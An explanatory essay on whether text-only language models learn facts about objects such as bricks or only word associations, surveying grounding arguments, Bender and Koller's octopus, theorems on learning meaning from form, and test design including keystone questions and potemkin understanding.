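# Can tests tell whether a text-trained model knows about bricks or only about the word "brick"?

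## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next in a given passage. Its developers train it by running it over an enormous amount of writing and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well, rather than by entering facts by hand. It can then hold a conversation, write an essay or answer questions about objects such as bricks. Some language models are text-only, which means their developers trained them on text and never on images, sound, video or data from robots. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have disagreed for years about whether such a model can learn facts about bricks or only which words turn up near "brick". Much of the disagreement is about what would count as a test.

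"What are bricks used for?" is hardly any use as a test, because building manuals, encyclopedias and school essays answer it so often that a model that had only absorbed their phrasing would still say "building walls". A more useful question is whether a brick will stay on top of an upside-down paper cup on a table. Few texts describe this, and the answer depends on how much the brick weighs, how much load the cup's paper wall can carry, and whether the middle of the brick is over the cup.

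Two hypotheses could explain how a model answers questions like these. On the word-pattern account, a model's answers about an object come only from which words and phrases occur together in its training text. On the object-knowledge account, the model has learned facts about the object itself, which it can combine and apply to cases that no text describes. Both accounts predict the answer "building walls", but they predict different answers to some versions of the cup question, though the distinction is imperfect. In ordinary prose, "brick" often appears near "heavy" and "smash", and "paper" near "thin" and "flimsy", so a model relying on those associations would probably answer that the cup collapses, even if someone moved the brick. If the object-knowledge account is right, the answer should change when a relevant fact changes. A brick centred on a sturdy cup may stay put, but one with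 most of its length hanging over one side falls off, however strong the paper is.

A single answer is weak evidence either way. A coin toss gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, and an experienced bricklayer could misjudge a paper cup. The disagreement is about the pattern of answers across many such cases, especially those where no sentence in the training text states the answer.

### From text to an answer

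The units of prediction are tokens. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one: a tokenizer might split "highest" into "high" and "est". Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe language modelling as the task of predicting the next element of a sequence from the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such predictions:

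P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance of one token given everything to its left. The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. The largest version of Llama 2, an older model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*).

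When the model is in use, there is no right answer to check against. A person supplies a prompt, which is the text for the model to continue. The model picks a token, adds it to the end and computes again from the longer text. When it answers a question about a brick, it is continuing the text of that question.

Most people never use a model in that raw state, because developers usually fine-tune it first, which means they continue its training on a smaller, chosen body of material. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, mention LaMDA, which Google trained on general text and then fine-tuned on dialogue. More recent training goes much further. For example, Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 in simulated workplaces, where an automatic check passed or failed the finished job for some tasks (*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai documentation, 2026). The jobs Z.ai describes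 are in programming and computer security and don't involve bricks, but a model trained this way has been trained to do more than predict the next word.

Those who think a text-trained model knows about bricks and those who think it knows only about the word "brick" agree that the goal of next-word prediction makes no reference to objects. They disagree about what a network has learned once it predicts well. Knowing that bricks are heavy would help someone guess the next word of a story about a dropped brick, so a network might learn such facts in training, but the training goal does not settle whether it does.

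### How much a "word pattern" can hold

People who say that a model has learned "just patterns in words" can mean very different things. The simplest such patterns are counts. A bigram model estimates the probability of a word from the single word before it, by dividing the number of times the pair occurs by the number of times the earlier word occurs. If "brick" appears 1,000 times in a collection of text and "wall" follows it 200 times (invented figures), the model gives "wall" a probability of 0.2 after "brick". Longer windows take in more context, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that long sequences are rare, and that any sequence that never occurred gets a probability of zero. "A brick on an upturned paper cup" may well be such a sequence. A common fix is to add one to every count, which removes the zero but adds no information about bricks or cups.

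The linguist Zellig Harris proposed the idea behind a richer kind of pattern in the 1950s, and J. R. Firth summed it up as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so a program can detect that the two are related without a definition of either. Static word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence. The lists are computed from co-occurrence (how often words appear near one another in a body of text), so words that appear near similar words get similar lists, even if they never appear side by side. The lists also preserve some relations between words. As Millière and Buckner recount, taking the list for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen".

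Static embeddings don't separate a word's meanings, so "bank" has one list of numbers for both the riverside and the financial kind. And if a program represents a sentence by averaging the lists of its words, it loses word order, so "the brick is on the cup" and "the cup is on the brick" come out the same. Experimenters use static embeddings as a baseline because a model that reliably gives different and correct answers about those two arrangements can't be relying on averaged word lists alone. That rules out only one form of the word-pattern account, since plenty of word patterns are sensitive to order.

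The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, captures far more of them. Its central mechanism, self-attention, computes how much weight each token should give to the other tokens in view, then mixes in information from them accordingly. The numbers that represent "brick" inside the network therefore differ between "a brick wall" and "a brick of cheese", and the network can keep track of a topic or a character through whole paragraphs. It can also memorise. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks learned the labels of millions of examples even though the labels had been assigned at random, so there was no rule to discover. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a reply to anything a questioner might ask. Millière and Buckner propose treating this kind of lookup as the null hypothesis about language models, the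 default explanation that evidence has to rule out. They think the evidence does rule it out, because models blend patterns from their training text into new outputs.

A test can rule out the word-pattern account only in some stated form. If neighbour counts cannot explain a result, static embeddings still might, and if neither can, the context-dependent patterns of a large network still might. Mitchell and Krakauer go further, suggesting that for models of this size any test may contain correlations too intricate for humans to notice, and that these could allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding.

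That worry is fair, but the word-pattern account becomes untestable if "word pattern" covers anything a network could compute from text. Even a text-only model with an excellent working knowledge of bricks would have got it from patterns in text, so no result could count against the account. Mitchell and Krakauer raise this difficulty when they ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious" if they served the same function as human understanding. Anyone defending the word-pattern account should therefore say beforehand which patterns count and what those patterns could not produce.

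### Facts, reference and experience

"Knowing about bricks" can also mean three different things. A person can know facts about bricks, such as that they are heavy, do not bend and soak up some water; can use the word "brick" to refer to bricks; and can have seen a brick or felt its weight. Most adults have all three kinds of knowledge, which makes them easy to confuse, but a person can have one without another. Nearly everyone knows facts about the surface of the Moon, though hardly anyone has touched it. A bricklayer who speaks no English has handled thousands of bricks but never refers to them with the English word.

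Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the gap between words and experience with "tickle". A model can use the word correctly but has never had the sensation, and on the view they describe, understanding a tickle means connecting the word to that sensation, not to another word. The case for treating facts separately from experience is strongest where relations matter more than sensations. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, describes a relevant experiment in Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* (2024). Computers specify colours by numerical codes, which a language model could recite from memory because they are all over the internet. Pavlick's team therefore shifted the codes, telling the model that "yellow" went with the code for green, and so on. When the researchers then asked for green, the model gave the correspondingly shifted code. Pavlick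 concludes that the model was applying relations between colours and had not just memorised a list, though the result does not show that it had seen green.

Reference is the hardest of the three to test, because two people could look at the same thousand correct answers about bricks and still disagree about whether the model's word "brick" refers to anything. Pavlick holds that using "apple" to mean an apple requires a concept of an apple that exists whether or not anyone says the word, though she grants that not every researcher agrees. Others require symbol grounding, a connection between a symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for, and argue that text cannot supply one.

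Tests of behaviour mainly measure knowledge of facts. Anyone with a brick and a cup can check whether the brick stays on the cup and compare the result with a model's answer. No such answer could show that the model had felt a brick's rough surface, because people have written down what bricks feel like and a model can repeat it. From here on, the object-knowledge account is a claim about facts, so it could be true of a model that lacks experience, and perhaps reference as well.

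### Which current models are text-only

The label "large language model" no longer guarantees that a system learned from text alone. Van Duijn and colleagues say that the term in their book sometimes covers systems that also process images, and that they note the difference only where it is important. So one has to check what each model was trained on, and as of October 2026, finding a strong model that is still text-only takes some searching.

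The best candidate for a text-trained model is GLM-5.3, Z.ai's flagship, which Z.ai says currently takes "text-only inputs". Text-only training is the likelier explanation, but the statement does not prove it, because a developer could train a network on pictures and then release it with no way to submit one. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 is competitive with other recent models on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. The table on the model card for *GLM-5.3* lists scores of 88.2 for GLM-5.3, 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

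Other developers are moving away from text-only models. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese developer, released V4.1-Flash with built-in visual understanding, retired V4-Flash and began phasing out the larger V4-Pro. In August it had presented an image-reading version of V4-Flash as the first multimodal model of the V4 family ("multimodal" means able to process more than one kind of data), which implies that the earlier V4 models had no vision. DeepSeek made that version by adding visual components to the V4-Flash design and continuing the training. Comparing it with the original V4-Flash on the brick and the cup would be interesting, although differences between them might not come from vision alone, since continued training can change more than a model's access to pictures.

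Leading models now commonly accept images. OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 that did so in 2023, and the comparison site LLM Stats (2026) lists GPT-5.3 Chat, from March 2026, as accepting them. Claude Opus 4.8 apparently does too, since DeepSeek compares its own model with it on multimodal tasks. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July, was trained on text, images, audio and video from the start, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*.

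If one of these systems gets the paper cup right, it may have learned the relevant facts from pictures, so the result does not answer the question about text. If it gets the cup wrong, we cannot simply blame learning from words. DeepSeek says it added vision because it opens up more uses for software agents, and a program that has to read a screenshot needs vision however much it has learned about bricks. The move to images is therefore not an admission that text was not enough to teach a model about objects.

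The answer affects what forecasters should expect from further investment. If text teaches facts about objects, then more text and more computing power may be enough for competence across a wide range of tasks, which is roughly the view behind the slogan "Scale is all you need" that Mitchell and Krakauer quote. If it does not, progress will depend on other kinds of data or on different designs. Mitchell and Krakauer also quote an opposing essay's claim that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Even if text can teach a model about bricks, there may not be much more human writing left to train it on, since Van Duijn and colleagues note that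 developers have already used almost the entire internet.

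## Thought experiments and proofs about learning from text alone

Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued for something close to the claim that nobody can learn about objects from text alone, even in principle. If that claim were true, asking a text-only model about bricks and paper cups would have little point, because its right answers would have to come from something other than knowledge. Others have tried to prove how much a learner could recover from text, using assumptions about the people who write it.

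### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds more characters, and looks those up too, without ever reaching anything else. Someone who already speaks English might eventually work out the meanings, since they can guess what a dictionary is likely to contain. Someone with no first language would have no way to start. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. If every symbol in a machine connects only to other symbols, what makes any of them stand for a thing in the world, apart from the interpretation of people who read the output?

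Harnad thought that only a small stock of words had to connect to things directly, through the senses, and that a learner could pick up other words from descriptions that use those. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the phrase "a horse with stripes" and then identify one at the zoo. Someone who has lifted heavy things and broken brittle ones can likewise learn a good deal about bricks from one sentence, but a text-only model starts with no words connected to things through the senses.

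More than thirty years later, Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024) applied this to ChatGPT. He holds that learning from verbal description depends on direct contact with things, so a system that never had the contact does not understand, however well it writes. He also admits that nobody understands how ChatGPT does as well as it does, and offers only "hunches" about regularities that appear in language at a very large scale. Alan Turing's test asks whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation. Harnad's stronger version requires a robot that can also pass for a person in what it does with things, such as putting the brick on the cup.

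A text-only model fails the stronger test because it has no arms, so its failure is no evidence about whether it knows that the cup will buckle. The dictionary argument is strong when applied to reference, the link between "brick" and bricks, but weaker when applied to facts. Suppose the Chinese dictionary had an appendix listing which objects had crushed which others, and which were sturdier. A reader who could not connect a single character to an object could still correctly predict pairs missing from the list. For example, if one object crushes a second, and the second is sturdier than a third, the first will probably crush the third.

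In *Meaningful*, a 2019 comic dialogue on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander attacked the idea that anyone has direct contact with the world. Two children argue about an AI's sentence about boys splashing each other with water. One child says the AI understands water. The other says it has only learned that "water" near "splash" goes with "wet". Two chemists overhear them, and one makes the same complaint about the children, who know that a clear, shiny look goes with a cold, wet feeling but have never heard of hydrogen. An angel then says the same of the chemists. In a comment under the dialogue, Alexander wrote that one system of knowledge can correlate with another, but that he saw no sense in which either is grounded in "the Real Thing".

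That is a good answer to anyone who thinks we perceive objects directly through sight and touch. It does not show that text carries enough information about water. Unlike the model, the child can also throw the bucket and see what happens, which the joke leaves out. One of Alexander's readers, posting as daneelssoul, predicted that even a very advanced GPT would learn nothing about how to add from a book about addition with no worked sums, because it treats text as English to imitate and never as instructions about something. Current chatbots do follow written rules for newly invented games, but their developers train them to follow instructions, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-2, the model under discussion.

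### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument in the field comes from two linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They use "form" for the observable part of language, such as letters on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and write it as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression such as "Open the window!" and i is what a speaker intends to convey with it. Understanding, in their account, means working out i from e. Since a text-only model is trained on the expressions without the intents, they conclude that it cannot learn the pairing, whatever its design and however much training text it has.

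A lot depends on that definition, which the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill rejected in a 2022 paper. They argued that much of a concept's meaning comes from how it relates to other concepts. On this view, much of the meaning of "brick" lies in its relations to walls, mortar, weight and breaking, and a language model could have a concept with those relations. They added that to find out whether a model does, researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other, because they can't tell from its training data or training goal.

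The usual objection to conceptual role theories of meaning is that the same web of relations can fit more than one set of things. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written, nearly all the relations between words would stay the same. This is a serious problem for a theory of reference but a smaller one for predictions about bricks, since an overhanging brick falls off a cup whichever side we call left.

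In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time O can predict how B will respond to A, and perhaps notices that certain words occur in similar contexts and can replace one another. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

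This could work for a while. Most of what A and B send each other is small talk about their days, which has a mainly social purpose, so O only has to produce something coherent that sounds like B.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions, and asks how B got on with it and what to improve. O has never seen a rope or a coconut and cannot build the catapult. But O has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B used to respond to messages about nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that reply. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller attribute this entirely to A, who assumes that whoever sends English sentences means something by them, and supplies a meaning herself.

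Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. O doesn't know what she means and cannot help. Bender and Koller say that O would fail the Turing test here if A survived long enough to notice the deception. They gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller say that O does not know what "coconut" refers to, because it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen reply by drawing on an older tradition in the philosophy of language. Hilary Putnam, who belonged to that tradition, admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he had learned it from a community of speakers whose use of the word traces back to the trees. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if this causal history is enough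 for Putnam's word to refer, it may be enough for a language model's words too, since the model got them from the same community.

This reply doesn't support the object-knowledge account, though, because a speaker can refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it, as Putnam did with elms. A model could refer to bricks in the same way and still believe that they float.

The rest of the argument is about facts, and it depends on the details of the story. O has heard only two people chatting, and they never explained levers, compared the strength of sticks or described a bear attack. A language model's training text includes engineering manuals and accident reports, and current chatbots readily offer advice about bears and sticks. A model could have read that advice somewhere, so its answers do not refute Bender and Koller. They also insist that it makes no difference how long O listens,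 because people keep forming new intentions about a changing world, and an octopus without meaning would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

This assumes that a learner either connects words to the world or memorises replies. The object-knowledge account is a third possibility. An octopus that had overheard enough talk of ropes could have learned that wet rope stretches and used this to warn A about her new design, without being able to recognise a rope. Bender and Koller's argument would rule this out only if text carried too little usable information about how ropes behave, which the octopus story assumes. Other researchers have tried to settle mathematically whether text carries enough.

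### Recovering values from assertions

Bender and Koller's second example is easier to make exact. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, the code-sharing site, but is never shown what any of the programs do when they run. It is then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and say that this is their point, because the training data leaves out what the test requires. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that state what output another piece of code should give. Bender and Koller granted this, but said a learner could use the tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

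In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied, in an idealised setting, how much a learner could get from as many such clues as it wanted. Programmers write lines such as "assert x == 3", which checks that x equals 3, and they usually expect these assertions to be true. English has similar sentences, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". The paper replaces all of these with an oracle, an imaginary source that always correctly answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner succeeds if it can represent every expression so that a second program can tell from the representations whether any two expressions are equal in any context.

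The first theorem shows that the learner can work out which expressions are equal in a strongly transparent language, where an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is 8 everywhere. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries the oracle about each one until it finds a string equal to the expression. It then uses that string's position in the order as the expression's representation. The search stops at "8" for both "2+6" and "4+4", so the two get the same representation. The learner gets every equation right without learning that 8 is a quantity of anything.

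The second theorem covers a family of small programs modelled on Python. Each program contains a number n written in the text, a constant M whose value the learner does not know, and a function that returns "True" when n is less than M. The learner must decide whether the function always equals "True". It may ask about as many values of n as it likes, but it must eventually stop. Suppose it asks about 5, 80 and 1,000 and the answer is yes each time. These answers fit an infinite M, for which the function is always true, but they also fit an M of 1,001, for which the function becomes false when n reaches 1,001. Wherever the learner stops, some finite M larger than every n it has tried would give the same answers as an infinite M, so no procedure can work for the whole family.

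Merrill and colleagues think a similar limit probably applies to natural language, where the values of pronouns and names also change with context, but they say they prove nothing about it. The proof depends little on text. A person who ran the programs at 5, 80 and 1,000 and watched the screen would be just as unable to tell what happens at 1,001. Yet we say that people know bricks fall, even though nobody has dropped every brick. The theorem also counts a single wrong equation as failure. And the limit is weaker if n is bounded. If n never goes above a million, about twenty questions are enough, because each one can halve the remaining range of values for M.

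The distinction between the two kinds of language matters for real networks. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained models only on expressions from an artificial logic language. When the language was strongly transparent, the models could consistently evaluate expressions and compare their values. Performance dropped substantially when they removed that property and kept everything else the same. The models therefore learned something beyond form from form alone, though in a language far more regular than English.

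### Recovering entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "The brick is on the cup" entails "Something is on the cup", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the thing on the cup might be a book. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved that entailment can be detected from how likely people are to write one sentence after another.

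In their simplest case, writers pick true sentences at random. Suppose a toy world has either a brick or a book on the cup, with equal chances, and the only possible sentences are the two about the cup. Each text is two sentences long. If the brick is there, both sentences are true, and the writer is equally likely to pick either one each time. If the book is there, only "Something is on the cup" is true, so the writer writes it twice.

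| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The brick is on the cup | The brick is on the cup | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| The brick is on the cup | Something is on the cup | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| Something is on the cup | The brick is on the cup | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| Something is on the cup | Something is on the cup | 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8 |

After the brick sentence, the writer is as likely to continue with "Something is on the cup" as to repeat the brick sentence. These two probabilities are equal exactly when the first sentence entails the other. Starting from "Something is on the cup", the two probabilities are 1/8 and 5/8, so it does not entail the brick sentence. Someone who had only these four probabilities, and didn't know what a cup is, could work out which sentence entails which.

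Real writers don't pick true sentences at random, so the main theorem uses a more realistic kind. These writers are "Gricean", after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be informative without going on too long. The probability of a text rises with the information it gives a reader and falls with its cost, which can be its length. Writing x and y for the two sentences and $ for the end of the text, the theorem states that x entails y exactly when

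p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The right-hand side measures how likely the writer is to repeat y immediately, compared with stopping. Repetition gives the reader no new information, so if y is as redundant after x as it is after y itself, x must already contain the information in y. An erratum later weakened the theorem, because the equation can also hold when x and y nearly contradict each other.

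The proof applies to an "ideal" model, as the title says, meaning one whose probabilities match those of the writers perfectly. By the paper's estimate, applying the test to four-word sentences by counting sentences in a body of text would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as much. A neural network can estimate probabilities for sentences it has never seen, but the formula depends on the probability that people say the same thing twice in a row. They seldom do, so training does little to make the network's estimate of that probability accurate. The experiments in the paper avoided the problem by using an artificial language of seven utterances and simulated Gricean writers. In that setting, simple word-counting models separated entailed pairs from the rest at better than chance.

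Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using several collections of English sentence pairs that people had labelled. It worked well above chance, though far from perfectly, and on the broad collections it generally worked better for models that were better at predicting text. But the results mostly ran in the opposite direction to the theory. The theory predicts that writers avoid sentences that their last sentence already entailed, whereas the models gave those sentences higher scores than the others. Only some constructions, such as sentences joined with "and" or "or", followed the predicted direction.

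The researchers suspected that people repeat themselves more than Grice's ideal speaker would, so they checked books, news, Wikipedia and online reviews. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. They roughly estimated that a strict Gricean writer would produce such a sentence about once in 100,000. People repeat things for emphasis and to sum up. For example, a reviewer describes watery oysters for several sentences, then concludes that the oysters were disappointing.

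This result counts against the strongest form of Bender and Koller's claim, since relations between meanings affect the probabilities of text, and models trained on text learn some of them. It also shows how easily a theorem about idealised writers can be wrong about real ones. The result is also limited for bricks because it concerns entailment. If a brick is on the cup, it follows that something is on the cup, but no sentence about the brick's position entails that the cup collapses, which depends on physics. The idealised writers also only have to believe what they write, so a falsehood that everyone believed would look just like a fact. And a writer who avoids telling readers what they already know will rarely mention that bricks don't bend.

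### Why right answers do not reveal how a system produced them

The philosopher Lisa Titus would still deny that a model understands sentences even if its probabilities track what they mean. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (Titus, 2024), she says a system understands only if the meanings of its internal states help causally explain its behavior, and she thinks language models probably don't meet this condition. Where people place words correlates strongly with what they mean by them, so a system that tracks only placement will produce text that looks meaningful. The models, as she puts it, piggyback on human understanding. She extends the argument to image generators such as DALL-E, so she would not expect adding pictures to be enough to solve the problem.

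Titus's explanation fits the evidence from entailment quite well, because that evidence consists of correlations between word placement and meaning. But it gives no reason to think that a system trained on word placement can learn only placement. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, yet it has produced animals that know where the water is. Titus discusses a version of this reply, which holds that models become sensitive to meaning because this helps them predict, and calls it the most interesting reply she considers. She agrees that tracing causes inside a network is a promising way to check, but finds the existing evidence weak. She objects to inferring understanding directly from behaviour that looks meaningful.

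Ned Block's 1981 lookup machine shows why that step can fail. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length, say an hour. Whenever the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. Every reply is sensible because a programmer thought of it beforehand.

If a model answers a thousand questions about bricks correctly, a lookup table with one row per question could give the same answers. This is true for any finite number of questions, so no set of answers can prove how a system arrived at them.

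Proof is a high standard, however, and Block's machine is far too big to build. In a more modest test, an examiner could pick five different objects from a list of 200 and ask whether they would stand if stacked in a given order. There are about 304 billion such stacks. If a model had memorised one in every thousand, and the examiner drew ten stacks at random after its training had ended, the chance that it had memorised all ten would be one in 10³⁰. Pure lookup is therefore an extremely implausible explanation of a high score on fresh questions from a large enough set. Such questions are much less effective at ruling out the possibility that the model has learned some loose pattern, such as "books are usually fine at the bottom", and can apply it to stacks it has never seen.

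### Looking for cases where the two accounts diverge

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had also tried to catch out GPT-3 with a trick prompt, proposed a way to choose better questions. His example is a diary whose writer records the weather in London. A model reads the entries so far and has to produce the next one. It could simply continue the text, since entries about rain often follow entries about rain. Or it could work out from the diary what the weather has been, predict the next day's weather, and then predict what the writer would say about it. On most days both processes give a believable entry, so we can't tell from the entry which one the model used.

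So Armstrong looks for days when the two processes would make different predictions. Suppose the writer promises in the last entry to go away for two days, leaving the diary at home, if tomorrow is sunny. A process that tracks the weather and forecasts sun should predict blank pages. One that only continues the text will probably produce another entry, because nothing in particular would make it stop. Extreme weather could also lead to different predictions. A snowstorm might leave the writer stuck at home with time for a very long entry, or stuck at work and unable to write at all.

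Armstrong himself pointed out a weakness in the method. If the diary already contains several such promises, each followed by blank pages, a model can also get the right answer by continuing the pattern in the text. He applied the same caution to GPT-3's decent scores on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. He expected models to rely on patterns in the text wherever that worked well enough, because building a picture of the world from text is harder. They might then beat people in most situations and still fail in a few that people find easy.

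For the brick and the cup, this means choosing arrangements where the words' usual associations lead to the wrong answer. "Will the paper cup hold the brick?" is a poor question if both accounts predict the same reply. A better question says that the cup is upright and packed solid with dry sand. The sand would then take most of the load, although "brick" and "paper" would still suggest a collapse.

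A little arithmetic shows how much better. The probabilities here are invented. Suppose that a model with object knowledge would get a certain question right with probability 0.90, and that one relying on word patterns would get it right with probability 0.85. A right answer then favours object knowledge by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06 to 1. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. If the questions are independent, the ratios multiply, so twenty right answers in a row give

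(0.90 / 0.85)²⁰ ≈ 3.1

or about 3 to 1. A single question on which the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.30 gives 3 to 1 on its own.

Assuming a perfect score on the twenty easy questions overstates the evidence they are likely to provide, because a model with object knowledge would get all twenty right only about 12% of the time. Its expected score is eighteen. Each of the two wrong answers multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.15, so eighteen right and two wrong give about 1.2 to 1 in favour of object knowledge, which is close to no evidence. A wrong answer to the sharper question would also be informative, favouring word patterns by 0.70/0.10, or 7 to 1.

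How much the 3 to 1 ratio should change someone's view depends on their starting probability. Someone who thought the two accounts equally likely should now give object knowledge a probability of 75%, and someone who gave it 20% should go up to about 43%.

Both probabilities have to be estimated, and the one for word patterns is harder to estimate. An experimenter can measure how often a static word embedding succeeds on the same questions, but a large network may have learned patterns that no embedding captures. If the true word-pattern probability for the sharp question is 0.80 rather than 0.30, the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.1. Block's table is the extreme case, because somebody who writes it after seeing the answers can give each one a probability of 1. This is another reason to set the word-pattern probability before the model answers.

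The multiplication also assumes independence, meaning that under either account, getting one question right doesn't make getting the next one right more likely. Questions about objects are seldom independent. If a model has learned one phrase about paper cups that happens to give the right answer, it will probably get every rewording of the question right for the same reason. Twenty rewordings may then provide little more evidence than one question, still near 1.06 to 1.

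## Why a test that works for people may fail for a language model

A physics teacher can usually tell whether a pupil understands balance by asking three or four good questions. If the pupil gets them right, the teacher assumes that the pupil could have answered hundreds of others. The assumption is reasonable because people misunderstand balance in a few familiar ways, and an experienced teacher knows which question exposes each of them. Without that assumption, the right answers would show little beyond the pupil's ability to answer those particular questions.

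Language models learn differently from people, so they may also make mistakes that no teacher has seen. If so, a model could pass a good exam about bricks and still give absurd answers to questions the examiner thought too easy to include.

### Keystone questions

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) expresses the teacher's assumption mathematically. It treats a person's understanding of a concept as a function f, which takes any relevant piece of text and returns 1 if the person would accept it as a valid use of the concept and 0 if not. One of these functions, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the functions that people actually have, mistaken ones included, and F_l contains the ones that language models could have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which the only function in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S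 is f* itself.

Their example is the haiku, which has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two are enough to reveal the mistake.

The same idea works for bricks. Suppose people have only two wrong ideas about whether a block will stay on a sturdy tin. Some think that light things stay put, and others think that heavy things always topple off. An examiner could ask about a brick and a block of foam, each either centred on the tin or with three-quarters of its length hanging over the edge.

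| Idea | Brick, centred | Brick, overhanging | Foam, centred | Foam, overhanging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | stays | falls | stays | falls |
| Light things always stay | stays | falls | stays | stays |
| Heavy things always topple | falls | falls | stays | falls |
| An idea that no person has | stays | falls | falls | falls |

The centred brick and the overhanging foam form a keystone set. A person who gets both right can't have either of the wrong ideas, so the examiner can skip the other two questions. But a model could answer as in the last row, perhaps because "foam" appears near "light" and "blows away" in its training text. It would pass the two-question exam but get the centred foam wrong, a question the examiner would have no reason to ask a person.

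Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. They conclude that keystone questions are valid for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models can misunderstand a concept in the same ways people can. This is a little stronger than necessary, because the questions would also work if models made only some of the mistakes that people make. The questions become unreliable when a model makes mistakes that no person makes.

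### Defining a concept and then using it

To find out whether models make such mistakes, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as the zero-sum game), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

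The models then had to use the concepts they had defined. One task was to decide whether an example was an instance of the concept. Another was to produce an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity". The third was to edit an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to complete a four-line poem in that scheme, it offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out". It then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

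Even when models defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got a little over a quarter of the classification questions wrong, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is no better than a coin toss.

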